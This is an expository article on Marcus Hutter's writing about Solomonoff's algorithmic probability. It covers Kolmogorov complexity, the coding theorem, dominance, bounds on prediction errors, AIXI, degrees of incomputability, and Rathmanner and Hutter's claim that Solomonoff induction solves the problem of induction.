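# Marcus Hutter's expository writing on algorithmic probability and Solomonoff's legacy

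## Solomonoff's idea and the texts in which Hutter explains it

Algorithmic probability assigns a probability to any string of data before there is any evidence about what produced it. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American researcher with a background in physics, proposed it in 1960 as the foundation for a general theory of induction, which is reasoning from observed data to predictions or hypotheses that the data do not logically guarantee. Marcus Hutter, a researcher at DeepMind and the Australian National University, has explained the theory in encyclopedia articles, a long philosophical essay and two books.

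### Bayes' rule and the missing prior

The theory starts from a gap in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs. If D is some observed data and h is a hypothesis that might account for them, the rule is

P(h|D) = P(D|h) × P(h) / P(D)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in. On the right, P(D|h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone has seen the data. P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. The likelihood is often straightforward to compute, as Hutter, Legg and Vitányi (2007) remark in *Algorithmic probability*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Scholarpedia, but the prior is harder to determine.

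The posterior can depend heavily on the prior. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3. With no further knowledge to favor either value, he gives each a prior of 1/2. Suppose the coin now lands heads three times in a row. The likelihoods are 1/27 and 8/27, so the posterior for 2/3 is 8/9. Someone who had given 2/3 a prior of only 1% would reach a posterior of about 7% after the same tosses. Both people have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and the axioms of probability, from which the rule follows, provide no basis for preferring either prior.

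A general theory of induction has to handle infinite lists of hypotheses. Belief can't be split evenly across such a list, the way it can between two coins, because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to one.

### A computer fed with random bits

Solomonoff proposed feeding random bits to a universal computer as its program and giving data a higher prior probability the more often the computer prints them. In *Universal Learning Theory*, Hutter (2011) calls this possibly the simplest way to represent the theory's central quantity, though it takes some computer science to see why it should favor sensible explanations.

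The computer is a Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has an endless tape, a head that reads or writes one symbol at a time and then moves to a neighboring cell, and a finite table of rules for what to do next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can compute anything a person could by following a fixed procedure. Each machine performs only the task in its table. A universal Turing machine reads another machine's table, written as a string of bits, and then behaves like that machine. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) compare this with an ordinary computer, where the hardware is one machine and every program running on it is another.

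The measure of simplicity is program length in bits. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two thousand-digit numbers, one random and the other all 9s. Both take a thousand digits to write down, but "one thousand 9s in a row" completely describes the second in about two dozen characters, and a one-line loop can print it. The phrase "a random thousand digit number" is also short, but it doesn't identify the first number because it fits a great many others equally well. A program for that number therefore has to contain its digits. The length of the shortest program that prints a string and then halts is the string's Kolmogorov complexity.

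Someone could make a long, messy string look simple by designing a programming language in which the single letter *j* stands for that string, so that the program "print j" produces it. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that writing the program in assembly language, the basic instructions of the processor, exposes the trick because the code must then contain the whole string. The general result behind this reply is the invariance theorem, which guarantees that changing the universal machine alters the complexity of every string by at most a fixed number of bits, but does not limit how large that number can be.

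If a fair coin decides each bit fed to the universal machine, the chance of producing a particular program of n bits is 2^(-n), which is about one in a thousand for ten bits and one in a million for twenty. The loop that prints a thousand 9s takes about 250 bits even as plain text. A program for the random number needs more than 3,300 bits for its digits alone, so the machine will print the 9s enormously more often. Longer programs for the 9s also count, though each has a much smaller chance. Every explanation that fits the data therefore keeps some weight, with most of it on the simple ones.

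Solomonoff induction predicts by taking only the runs whose output begins with the data seen so far and finding what share of them continue with each possible next symbol. No computer can do this exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever print the data. A computer can only approximate the probabilities from below. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, an introduction to Solomonoff's early work, therefore credits Solomonoff with having "partially" resolved the problem of the prior. One universal distribution can replace any computable prior with almost the same predictions, but it is incomputable.

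### From a technical report to a theorem

The idea took almost two decades to reach its present form. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011), Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago from 1946 to 1950 and discussed induction there with Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who taught an influential course on probability. In 1956 he spent the summer at the Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organizers, suggested that every mathematical problem comes down to finding the input from which a given machine computes a desired output. Solomonoff thought that predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning was an exception. McCarthy wondered whether a machine that had produced the beginning would produce a reasonable continuation if left running. This is very nearly the theory, but the participants did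 not develop it further.

Solomonoff published the first version of his idea in November 1960, in a report of the Zator Company, a small research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The report went to all Air Force contractors with even a vague interest in the subject. In it he proposed giving a sequence the probability 2^(-n) if its shortest binary description has n digits. The idea was right, but this form of it did not work. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, so the weights for each length add up to one and the weights for all lengths add up to infinity. Solomonoff added a factor to correct this. In his two-part 1964 paper, "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference", he improved the correction, counted all descriptions of a sequence instead of only the shortest, and proved the invariance theorem, but he still offered several competing formulas.

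Others reached the same idea by different routes. Andrei Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician who had given probability theory its modern axioms, arrived at the complexity measure in 1963–1964 while working on information and randomness, and published it in 1965. Gregory Chaitin, the third inventor, properly defined it in a 1969 paper. Solomonoff had come to complexity as a by-product of his search for a prior, and Vitányi, in *Ray Solomonoff, Founding Father of Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes that Solomonoff's papers apparently attracted little notice until Kolmogorov began citing them in 1968. Both of these histories are tributes by colleagues, but on priority they can quote Kolmogorov himself, who said he made his discovery independently of Solomonoff and at the same time.

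Leonid Levin heard of Solomonoff's work from Kolmogorov and at first struggled with its informality. In 1970 he gave the universal prior a rigorous definition that avoids the infinite sums, using a machine that reads its input bit by bit, with no marker for the end of the program, and adds to its output as it goes. Levin also proved dominance, meaning that the prior is never smaller than a fixed positive multiple of any alternative from a very broad class. However, the probabilities of the possible next symbols may add up to less than one, so the prior is a semimeasure and not a true probability distribution. Gács and Vitányi report that this bothered Solomonoff, who otherwise welcomed the new formalism. He continued to argue for a rescaled version.

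In 1978 Solomonoff used dominance to prove what Vitányi calls the one major result that justifies the method. If the data come from a computable probability distribution unknown to the predictor, the squared error of the predictions, averaged over the sequences that the distribution might produce and added up over infinitely many steps, stays below a finite limit. The simpler the distribution, the lower the limit. Vitányi illustrates this with a sequence in which every odd-numbered bit is random and the even-numbered bits spell out π in binary. The predicted probability for the odd bits settles at 1/2, the correct value, while the probability given to the correct bits of π approaches 1. The theorem gives no such limit when the source is not computable.

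### Hutter and his expositions

Hutter belongs to a later generation than Solomonoff. According to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, he has worked since 2000 on the foundations of inductive reasoning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), first at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute in Lugano, then at the Australian National University in Canberra. He moved to DeepMind in London in 2019 and remains an honorary professor in Canberra. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) combines Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory to define AIXI, an idealized agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Most of his expositions draw on that book. In *Universal Learning Theory*, he says the article is based on it and refers readers there for the proofs.

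Hutter wrote for different kinds of readers. His shortest introduction is *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007), subtitled "a brief non-technical guide to the field". It is not entirely non-technical, since it lists formulas without proofs, but much of the rest is in plain words. His essay with Samuel Rathmanner gives the most gradual explanation. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that Solomonoff's theory combines computer science, statistics, information theory and philosophy, and that few academics know enough of all four to follow it. They therefore expanded a dense paper that Hutter published in 2007 so that readers with minimal mathematics could follow the main argument, and dedicated the result to Solomonoff. The newest text is a textbook with David Quarel and Elliot Catt. Hutter describes it in his online bibliography, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, as suitable for late undergraduates.

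| Text | Year | Outlet | Intended reader | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Information Theory* | 2007 | Scholarpedia | Newcomers to the field | Short guide to the main concepts, with a map of the subfields |
| *Algorithmic probability* (with Shane Legg and Paul Vitányi) | 2007 | Scholarpedia | Readers at ease with mathematical notation | Definitions of the universal prior, its main properties and its uses |
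| *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* | 2007 | *Theoretical Computer Science* | Specialists | Case for the universal prior as a remedy for problems in Bayesian prediction, with some new results |
| *Universal Learning Theory* | 2011 | *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning* | Students and researchers in machine learning | "Mini-introduction" that condenses the 2005 book |
| *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (with Samuel Rathmanner) | 2011 | *Entropy* | Philosophers and scientists outside the field | Accessible, much longer treatment of the 2007 paper's argument |
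| *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (with David Quarel and Elliot Catt) | 2024 | Taylor and Francis | Late undergraduates | Textbook of more than 500 pages, with background mathematics and algorithms to implement |

Hutter also wrote a third Scholarpedia entry, *Algorithmic complexity*, which covers only the complexity measure. The university's repository lists him as its only author. The entry opens almost identically to the general guide, including the example of a string that repeats "01" (sixteen times in this entry, thirty-two in the guide). Hutter's bibliography for 2007 lists only the other two entries, so this one is probably later or separate work.

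### Four subfields and their names

The 2007 guide treats algorithmic probability as part of algorithmic information theory, the study of how much information a single object contains. Classical information theory deals with the average information in messages from random sources and has no measure for the information in one particular string. Hutter divides algorithmic information theory into four parts: Algorithmic "Kolmogorov" Complexity, Algorithmic "Solomonoff" Probability, Universal "Levin" Search and Algorithmic "Martin-Loef" Randomness. He adds a fifth heading for applications, including data compression and the physics of entropy.

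As described above, the complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program for it, and its probability is the chance that a random program prints it. Universal search solves a problem by running programs. Hutter introduces it with two algorithms, either of which might be faster. If both run side by side at half speed until one finds the answer, the total time is at most double what the faster one would take alone. Levin's method extends this to all programs at once. It gives a program of n bits the fraction 2^(-n) of the computing time and checks whether each output solves the problem. These are the same weights as in Solomonoff's prior, applied to time instead of probability. They also make the method impractical in its raw form, because if the best program is 100 bits long, the search may take 2^100 times as long as that program would on its own. Levin's related measure of complexity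 adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which makes the measure computable.

The last part covers randomness. The usual axioms of probability cannot express whether an individual string is random. Richard von Mises and others had tried to define random sequences by the frequencies of their digits. Equal numbers of 0s and 1s are not enough, as 010101... shows, and in 1939 Jean Ville found sequences that met the more refined definition of the time but lacked other properties expected of randomness. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf solved this by requiring a sequence to pass every effective test for randomness, meaning every test that a Turing machine can carry out. Chaitin and Claus-Peter Schnorr then connected this with complexity by showing that the sequences that pass are exactly those that no program can compress. Every long initial stretch of such a sequence needs a program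 at least as long as itself.

It is less clear how firmly universal search belongs among the four. Hutter counts it as a core subdiscipline in the preprint of the guide, but the same sentence in the Scholarpedia version lists only complexity, probability and randomness. Search still has its own chapter in that version and appears on the map.

Mathematicians, logicians and computer scientists came to the field with different habits, and Hutter notes that they never agreed on a common notation or vocabulary. Many of them named definitions after the inventor, which causes trouble when there were several inventors or when one definition is a slight variant of another. As a compromise over credit, Hutter gives each part of the field a descriptive name and puts a contributor's name inside it in quotation marks. For the whole field he prefers Chaitin's term, "algorithmic information theory", to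 the common alternative, "Kolmogorov complexity", because he finds it descriptive and impersonal.

The difficulty is plainest with complexity. Solomonoff had the idea first, and the version Hutter uses in the guide is mainly Levin's, yet the label bears Kolmogorov's name. Gács and Vitányi ask whether it should be called "Solomonoff complexity" and conclude that the established name is too entrenched to change. Hutter does not always follow his own scheme either. On his web page *Algorithmic Information Theory*, where he sorts about seventy researchers by subfield, he abbreviates the first part as KC, for Kolmogorov complexity.

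## How the encyclopedia articles build the theory

Hutter's encyclopedia articles reach the same quantity, M, from different starting points. In the Scholarpedia entry, Hutter and colleagues begin with the philosophical question of how probable a string should be before anyone knows its origin. In *Universal Learning Theory*, Hutter begins with a guessing game and counts the wrong guesses.

### Two old principles and a hundred 1s

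The Greek philosopher Epicurus recommended keeping every hypothesis that is consistent with the data. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data, so anyone who follows Epicurus must give every hypothesis a positive prior. Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is the principle of not assuming more than necessary, and people usually take it as advice to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits. Choosing only one hypothesis conflicts with Epicurus's advice, but a prior can satisfy both principles by giving every hypothesis some weight and simpler ones more.

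Hutter and colleagues then imagine an unknown process that prints one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips would produce this string with probability 2^(-100), or about 10^(-30), the same as any other 100-bit string. Yet hardly anyone would believe that a fair coin had produced it. Pierre-Simon Laplace made this observation around 1800 but could not quantify it.

Solomonoff quantifies the difference by using coin flips to write programs instead of strings. Suppose some 20-bit program prints the hundred 1s. That string is then at least 2^80 times likelier than before, while a string without any pattern becomes no likelier.

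### Programs that mark their own end

The modern definitions avoid the infinite sum of Solomonoff's first formula by restricting the form of the programs. A prefix machine gets no marker to show where its program ends and has to work out from the bits themselves when to stop reading. No valid program can therefore be the beginning of a longer one, since the machine would have stopped already. If 10 is a program, 100 and 101 are not. With U a universal machine of this kind and ℓ(p) the length of program p in bits, the two basic definitions are

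K(x) = the smallest ℓ(p) among programs p for which U outputs x and halts

m(x) = the sum of 2^(-ℓ(p)) over all programs p for which U outputs x and halts

K is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and m(x) is the probability that U prints exactly x when a fair coin supplies the program.

Kraft's inequality, a classical result about codes, implies that these weights sum to at most one. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a geometric proof, which assigns each program the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with that program. The program 0 gets the lower half of the interval, 10 the next quarter and 110 the eighth after that. A program of n bits always gets a stretch of length 2^(-n). Two stretches overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, and no two programs here are related that way, so the stretches fit side by side into an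 interval of length one.

Summed over all strings, m gives the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant. This total is less than one because some programs run forever, so m is a semimeasure. Rescaling m would make the total one, but Hutter and colleagues don't do this because it introduces other theoretical weaknesses.

Programs without end markers are slightly longer because they must also encode their own length. In his guide to the field, Hutter gives an upper bound of log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant, for the length of such a program for a number n. For a million, this is about 29 bits before adding the constant, compared with 20 for the binary digits alone.

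### The coding theorem

The shortest program for x contributes 2^(-K(x)) to the sum, so m(x) is at least that large. In 1974 Leonid Levin proved that it is not much larger:

-log m(x) = K(x) + O(1)

The term O(1) stays below a fixed limit for every x. According to this coding theorem, the longer programs together raise the probability of a string by at most a constant factor. This is surprising because a string might have an enormous number of long programs whose small contributions add up.

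*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* proves that a string x with a large total weight m(x) has a short program. A computer can approximate m from below by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one that halts. Each time the running total for x passes another power of two, 2^(-k), the proof reserves for x an unused stretch of the unit interval of length 2^(-k-1). The stretches for x add up to less than m(x), so there is room for every string. The longest of them is at least m(x)/4 long, and at least a quarter of that stretch corresponds to a single codeword, as in the picture for Kraft's inequality. Each string therefore gets a codeword of at most -log m(x) + 4 bits. U can simulate the machine that decodes these codewords using a fixed number of extra bits, which proves the theorem.

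### Dominance and the three definitions

Levin also proved that m dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure p, meaning every one that a program can approximate from below:

m(x) ≥ c × p(x) for all x

Hutter and colleagues give c as 2^(-K(p)), where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that approximates p. If that program has 50 bits, m gives every string at least 2^(-50) times the probability that p gives it. This factor is tiny, but it doesn't depend on the string's length, so the average loss per bit is negligible for a string of a million bits.

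A weighted average of all the semimeasures in the class dominates each of them, since it contains each with a positive weight. This average is difficult to approximate because no program can determine which other programs describe a semimeasure. The lecture notes solve this by following the successive approximations of every program and accepting a new approximation only if its total stays at or below one. This leaves programs that describe a semimeasure unchanged and turns the rest into programs that do.

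The class must be chosen carefully. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, proved that no semimeasure that a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy dominates all computable probability distributions. The class of all semimeasures that a computer can approximate in the weakest sense also has no member that dominates all the others. Of the classes he compared, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest that a function approximable in this sense can dominate.

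Hutter and colleagues describe m in three ways, as the semimeasure that dominates all others in its class, as the probability that a random program prints x, and as the distribution for which K gives the ideal code lengths. They argue that mathematicians usually regard an object as objectively important when such different definitions lead to it.

The agreement holds only up to a constant factor that depends on the choice of U, so the definitions single out a family of closely related functions instead of one. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, proved that replacing the fair coin with a biased one, or with almost any other computable source of random bits, yields exactly the same family once every universal machine is allowed. This makes algorithmic probability more robust, but it weakens any argument that the prior is right because a fair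 coin treats programs of equal length equally.

### From finished strings to growing sequences

The function m applies to complete strings, while prediction requires the probability that a sequence begins in a certain way. For this the articles use Levin's kind of machine, called a monotone machine, which need not halt. M(x) is the sum of 2^(-ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output starts with x, where "minimal" means that the program ends with the last bit the machine has read when it finishes printing x. The probability that the next symbol is a, given x, is then

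M(a|x) = M(xa) / M(x)

Some programs print x and then nothing more, which is why M, like m, is only a semimeasure.

M has the same dominance property as m, but the coding theorem carries over only in a weaker form. Hutter and colleagues state that -log M(x) is within a logarithmic term of K(x), and the gap can grow with the length of x. Levin conjectured that the difference would stay constant if K were replaced by the length of the shortest program whose output merely starts with x, but Péter Gács disproved this, as *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* recounts.

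The approximation M(x) ≈ 2^(-K(x)) is too coarse to use for prediction, because adding one bit to x changes K(x) by only a constant, and the approximation can be off by that much. Hutter warns that 2^(-K) and M do not always predict equally well, and that the proof of Solomonoff's theorem relies on properties of M that 2^(-K) lacks.

### Counting errors

In *Universal Learning Theory*, Hutter starts with sequences that follow a definite rule, such as 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test. The learner has a list of hypotheses H1, H2, H3 and so on. Each hypothesis specifies an entire infinite sequence, and one of them, Hm, is true. At each step the learner predicts the next symbol and then sees it.

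The simplest strategy is to use the first hypothesis on the list that still fits the data. Every error eliminates at least that hypothesis, so the learner makes at most m - 1 errors before settling on the true one. It makes all m - 1 errors if each hypothesis Hi predicts i ones followed by zeros forever, because each additional 1 rules out only one more hypothesis. The limit applies to errors and not to time, since a false hypothesis may fit the data for arbitrarily long.

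With a finite list of N hypotheses about a binary sequence, predicting by majority vote is much better. Each time the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so it makes at most log2 N errors. With 1,023 hypotheses, it makes at most nine.

A weighted vote works on an infinite list of hypotheses, where a plain vote is impossible. Hutter's example gives hypothesis Hi the weight (i + 1)^(-2), and these weights add up to about 0.64. If H1023 is true, its weight is 1/1024², or 2^(-20). Each error at least halves the total weight of the hypotheses that still fit the data, but that total can't fall below the weight of the true hypothesis. Since the total starts below one, there can be at most 20 errors instead of 1,022. The method also works with larger alphabets, but the limit is higher. With ten symbols, each error is guaranteed to remove only a tenth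 of the remaining weight, so there can be up to 131 errors.

### From votes to M

To cover every computable sequence, Hutter replaces the list with all programs for a universal machine. Each program represents the sequence it prints. Some programs print a few symbols and then nothing more, and because of the halting problem, no procedure can remove them all in advance. They do no harm, since a program that stops predicting drops out just like one that predicts wrongly.

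Each program gets the weight 2^(-length). This favors short programs, in line with Occam's razor, and Kraft's inequality ensures that the weights sum to at most one. If the true binary sequence has a program of 100 bits, the weighted vote of the programs makes at most 100 errors. After the learner has seen x, the programs still consistent with it have total weight M(x).

The learner can also use the weights as probabilities instead of taking a vote. Multiplying the probabilities that M gives to the actual symbols, one after another, gives the probability of the whole string:

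M(x1) × M(x2|x1) × … × M(xn|x1…xn-1) = M(x1…xn)

Let ℓ be the length of a program that prints the sequence. This program is one of those that contribute to M(x1…xn), so the product is at least 2^(-ℓ), however large n becomes. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

-log M(x1) - log M(x2|x1) - … - log M(xn|x1…xn-1) ≤ ℓ

For any probability z, 1 - z is no larger than -log z. The error at each step, which is one minus the probability M assigns to the symbol that comes next, is therefore no larger than the corresponding term in the sum. Over the whole infinite sequence, the errors total at most ℓ. For a 100-bit program the limit is 100, or 69.3 with natural logarithms. Infinitely many errors can have a finite total only if they shrink toward zero, so M eventually predicts any computable sequence with near certainty.

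### Random sequences

Real data are often noisy, and Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 extends the result to sequences that come from an unknown computable probability distribution μ. For a binary sequence, the error at each step is the difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to the next bit being 0. Hutter and colleagues state that the expected squared errors, added up over all steps, satisfy

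total ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2)/2

If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, the Scholarpedia formula gives a total of at most 34.7. Hutter adds O(1) to the same bound in his 2005 paper, so this figure leaves out a constant that depends on the machine.

The proof depends on dominance, which means that μ assigns any string at most 2^(K(μ)) times the probability that M assigns it, up to a constant factor. The natural logarithm of this ratio is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, whatever the string's length. The logarithm splits into one term for each prediction, and on average each term is at least twice the squared error. Summing the terms and dividing by two gives the theorem.

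In *Universal Learning Theory*, Hutter gives the limit as K(μ) ln 2 + O(1). This looks twice as large as the Scholarpedia limit because he adds the squared errors for every symbol in the alphabet, not just the errors in the probability of a 0. With two symbols, an overestimate for 0 comes with a nearly equal underestimate for 1, so the total roughly doubles, to 69.3 in the example. His formula here also covers alphabets with more than two symbols.

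Leaving the constant aside, a limit of 34.7 still allows M to be off by more than 0.1 at up to about 3,470 steps on average. In general, nobody can determine when these steps will come. Hutter adds that for most distributions, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable with any method.

### Decisions and AIXI

Predictions matter because people act on them. Hutter considers someone who must choose between sunglasses and an umbrella. The loss with sunglasses is 0 if the sun shines and 1 if it rains, while the loss with an umbrella is 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain. If the probability of rain is r, the expected loss is r with sunglasses and 0.1 + 0.2r with an umbrella, so sunglasses are better when r is below 1/8.

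Someone who makes such choices with M instead of the true distribution μ will lose more, but the square roots of the two total expected losses differ by at most the square root of 2K(μ) ln 2 + O(1). With K(μ) = 100 and the constant left out, this bound is about 11.8. If the expected loss with μ is 10,000, the loss with M is at most about 12,500. If the loss with μ is a million, M adds at most about 2.4%.

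AIXI extends this to situations where the agent's choices affect what happens next. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. A version of M that takes the agent's actions as extra input gives the probabilities of future observations and rewards. AIXI considers every possible course of events up to the end of its lifetime, much as a chess program searches a tree of moves. It averages over what the environment might do, assumes that it will choose the best action at each later step, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The Scholarpedia entry describes AIXI as "in some sense" optimal in an unknown environment. The qualification matters because AIXI may explore too little to overcome the bias of its prior, so its performance does not always approach the best possible, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff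 Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

### Degrees of incomputability

The articles say that M can only be approximated, but they say little about how much harder its predictions are to compute. Leike and Hutter give a short proof that M itself is not computable. If it were, a program could print, at each step, a bit that M gives a probability of at most 1/2. The probability of the first t bits would then be at most 2^(-t), which approaches zero. This contradicts dominance, by which the probability of a sequence produced by a program can never fall below some fixed positive number.

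A computer can still approximate M(x) from below, so every estimate is a guaranteed minimum. A prediction, however, is a conditional probability, which is the ratio of two such numbers. Finding more programs can raise either number, so the estimated ratio may rise or fall as it converges to the right value, and no estimate is a guaranteed minimum or maximum. Leike and Hutter proved that no method can approximate these conditional probabilities steadily from below or from above.

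The obvious repairs for the missing probability make M harder to approximate. Solomonoff's rescaled version can no longer be approximated from below, although computed estimates of it still converge. Another option is to exclude every program that prints only finitely many symbols, but for some universal machines, no computer can then produce estimates that converge to the result.

AIXI presents a similar difficulty. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no ordinary computation can approximate standard AIXI. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and a computer cannot always detect the tie. An agent that accepts an action within a small margin of the best can be approximated, provided the definition of value does not assume that the agent survives forever.

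### When the definitions coincide

*Universal Learning Theory* contains a second formula for the universal distribution. Hutter takes a weighted average of all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν, using the universal prior 2^(-K(ν)) as the weights. He says that this mixture agrees with M up to an "irrelevant" constant factor, and in a later formula he puts an equals sign between the corresponding expressions. M, which sums over programs with definite outputs, can match a mixture that includes random processes because a random process is itself an average of definite ones, as a fair coin is an average over all the sequences it might produce.

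Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, worked out when the agreement is exact. Every program for their universal machine consists of a code for some other machine, followed by input for that machine. Grouping the programs by code splits M into a weighted sum with one term per machine. Together, the machines produce every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so M is a mixture. Conversely, for any mixture with positive, lower semicomputable weights, they construct a universal machine whose M equals that mixture, leaving aside the empty string. The two definitions therefore yield exactly the same class of priors. However, the M of one particular machine need not equal the mixture whose weights come from the complexities on that same machine, and the two may agree only up to a constant factor.

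Some dominant semimeasures are not mixtures. Every mixture loses some probability at each step, because there are always programs that print n symbols and then stop. Wood and colleagues alter a dominant semimeasure so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. No probability is lost at that step, so the result is not a mixture, but it still dominates every semimeasure in the class. Since the proof of convergence needs only dominance, the predictions of such a prior also converge. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra properties of M bring any advantage.

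Sterkenburg repaired a gap in their proof. They had assumed that their list of machines was complete, but a list that covers every semimeasure may still omit some machines. He also questioned the argument in Hutter's 2005 book that the weights 2^(-K) are the best choice for a mixture because, up to a constant factor, they are at least as large as any others. Every universal mixture contains the mixture with the weights 2^(-K) as a component. Spreading that component's weight over the others leaves the overall mixture unchanged and gives weights with the same property. Since every universal mixture can be written this way, Sterkenburg calls the supposed optimality "meaningless".

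## The argument that Solomonoff solved the problem of induction

Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of inductive inference, a phrase that can refer to two problems. One is the question, asked by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, of what justifies any conclusion from experience. People assume that the future will resemble the past, but their only grounds are that it has done so before, and this reasoning is circular. The other problem is to find a formal system that determines how strongly to believe each hypothesis, given the data.

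Rathmanner and Hutter mainly claim to solve the second problem. They write that Solomonoff solved inductive reasoning in the same or a similar sense that classical logic solves deductive reasoning. Logic has axioms and a rule of inference, and set theory adds axioms general enough for all of mathematics. They compare the axioms of probability and Bayes' rule to logic, and Solomonoff's prior to set theory.

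### Prediction, updating and the urn

The argument starts by turning every inductive problem into the prediction of a sequence. Weather forecasting already has this form. To sort objects into classes, one can write down each known object followed by its class, add the new object at the end and predict the next entry. The same method works for estimating a function from examples. Sequence prediction doesn't produce a general law, but Rathmanner and Hutter consider predictions enough because decisions depend only on them.

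Bayes' rule then determines how to update on each new entry, but not which hypotheses to consider or what priors to give them. The traditional answer is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when nothing favors one possibility over another. Rathmanner and Hutter use an urn example to show that these probabilities depend on how one lists the possibilities.

Suppose someone draws 1,000 balls from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls, putting each one back. If every number of black draws from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, the probability of exactly 500 is 1/1001, or about 0.001. But one could equally well treat all 2^1000 sequences of colors as equally likely. Roughly 10^300 of them contain exactly 500 black draws, so the probability becomes about 0.025.

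The two assumptions also differ in what an observer can learn under them. If the first 999 balls are black, indifference over counts gives a probability of 1000/1001 that the last is black too, provided all orders with the same count are equally likely. Indifference over sequences still gives 1/2.

Even rewriting a quantity can change the answer. If the fraction of black balls is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, it is below 1/4 with probability 1/4. If its square root is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, the fraction is below 1/4 with probability 1/2. Using finer categories can also change the answer. With a uniform prior over mixes of black, white and colored balls, black balls are in the majority with probability 1/4, compared with 1/2 when the only categories are black and non-black.

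The universal prior largely avoids this. If a simple formula converts one description into another, switching between them adds only a few bits to a hypothesis's complexity, so the hypothesis's weight changes by at most a constant factor. Hutter proved this both for rewriting a quantity and for merging categories.

### A law that no evidence can support

Laplace assumed a uniform prior over the fraction of successes in a series of trials. Applied to ravens, his rule gives a seemingly sensible probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next raven is black after n black ravens and no others. But the same prior gives "all ravens are black" a probability of zero, because the law requires the fraction to be exactly 1 and a uniform density assigns zero probability to any single value. Evidence cannot raise a prior of zero, so even a million black ravens would not support the law.

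Stating the law in terms of observations doesn't help. In Hutter's formula, the probability that the next k ravens are all black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After 1,000 black ravens, the probability is 99% for the next ten, 0.1% for the next million and zero for an endless series.

The philosopher Patrick Maher proposed considering only finite populations, for which the law that all ravens are black has a positive probability that rises with each black raven observed. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that if there are a million ravens and the first 1,000 observed are all black, Maher's approach gives the law a probability of only 0.1%. They reject this as contrary to common sense and scientific practice. The weaker hypothesis that at least 99% of ravens are black reaches 99.996% under Laplace's prior, but settling for such hypotheses means giving up exact laws.

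The alternative is to give the law itself a positive prior. As an illustration, let its prior be 2^(-10), about 0.1%, and spread the rest uniformly over the possible fractions. If the law is true, 1,000 observed ravens are certain to be black. Under the uniform part, this has probability 1/1001. The posterior probability of the law is therefore

2^(-10) / (2^(-10) + (1 - 2^(-10))/1001) ≈ 0.49

After 10,000 black ravens, it is about 0.91.

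Other fractions, such as 1/2, may deserve the same treatment, and Rathmanner and Hutter see no natural place to stop. The universal prior gives a positive weight to every fraction that a computer can calculate, and simpler fractions get larger weights.

Solomonoff's M also works when observations are not independent random draws. If any computable process generates the observations and never produces a non-black raven, M's probability for the law approaches one. But after n black ravens, the probability that M assigns to an exception is about 2^(-K(n)), up to a constant factor, so it is oddly higher when n is a simple number like 1,000,000 than when n is 982,093. Hutter defends some caution at such "magic" numbers, citing the software problems that people anticipated for January 1, 2000. Someone unsure of the exact count would also average over many values of n, which smooths out the peaks.

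### White socks and old evidence

According to Nicod's criterion, a black raven supports the law that all ravens are black. The law is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", and a white sock is an instance of that. So white socks seem to support a law about ravens.

Rathmanner and Hutter accept this conclusion and argue that the amount of support is what matters. If only 1% of the blocks in a bucket are square, a red square supports "all square blocks are red" much more than another blue triangle does. Ravens are rare among objects, so a sock should provide only negligible support. But they admit nobody had proved that any formal system produces these amounts. They show that M eventually assigns the law a high probability, but leave open whether it gives the right degrees of support along the way.

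In *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that at some steps, seeing a black raven would lower the probability M assigns to the law that all ravens are black. Without Nicod's criterion, the argument that a non-black sock confirms this law no longer holds in general. They argue that the criterion is at fault, not Solomonoff induction.

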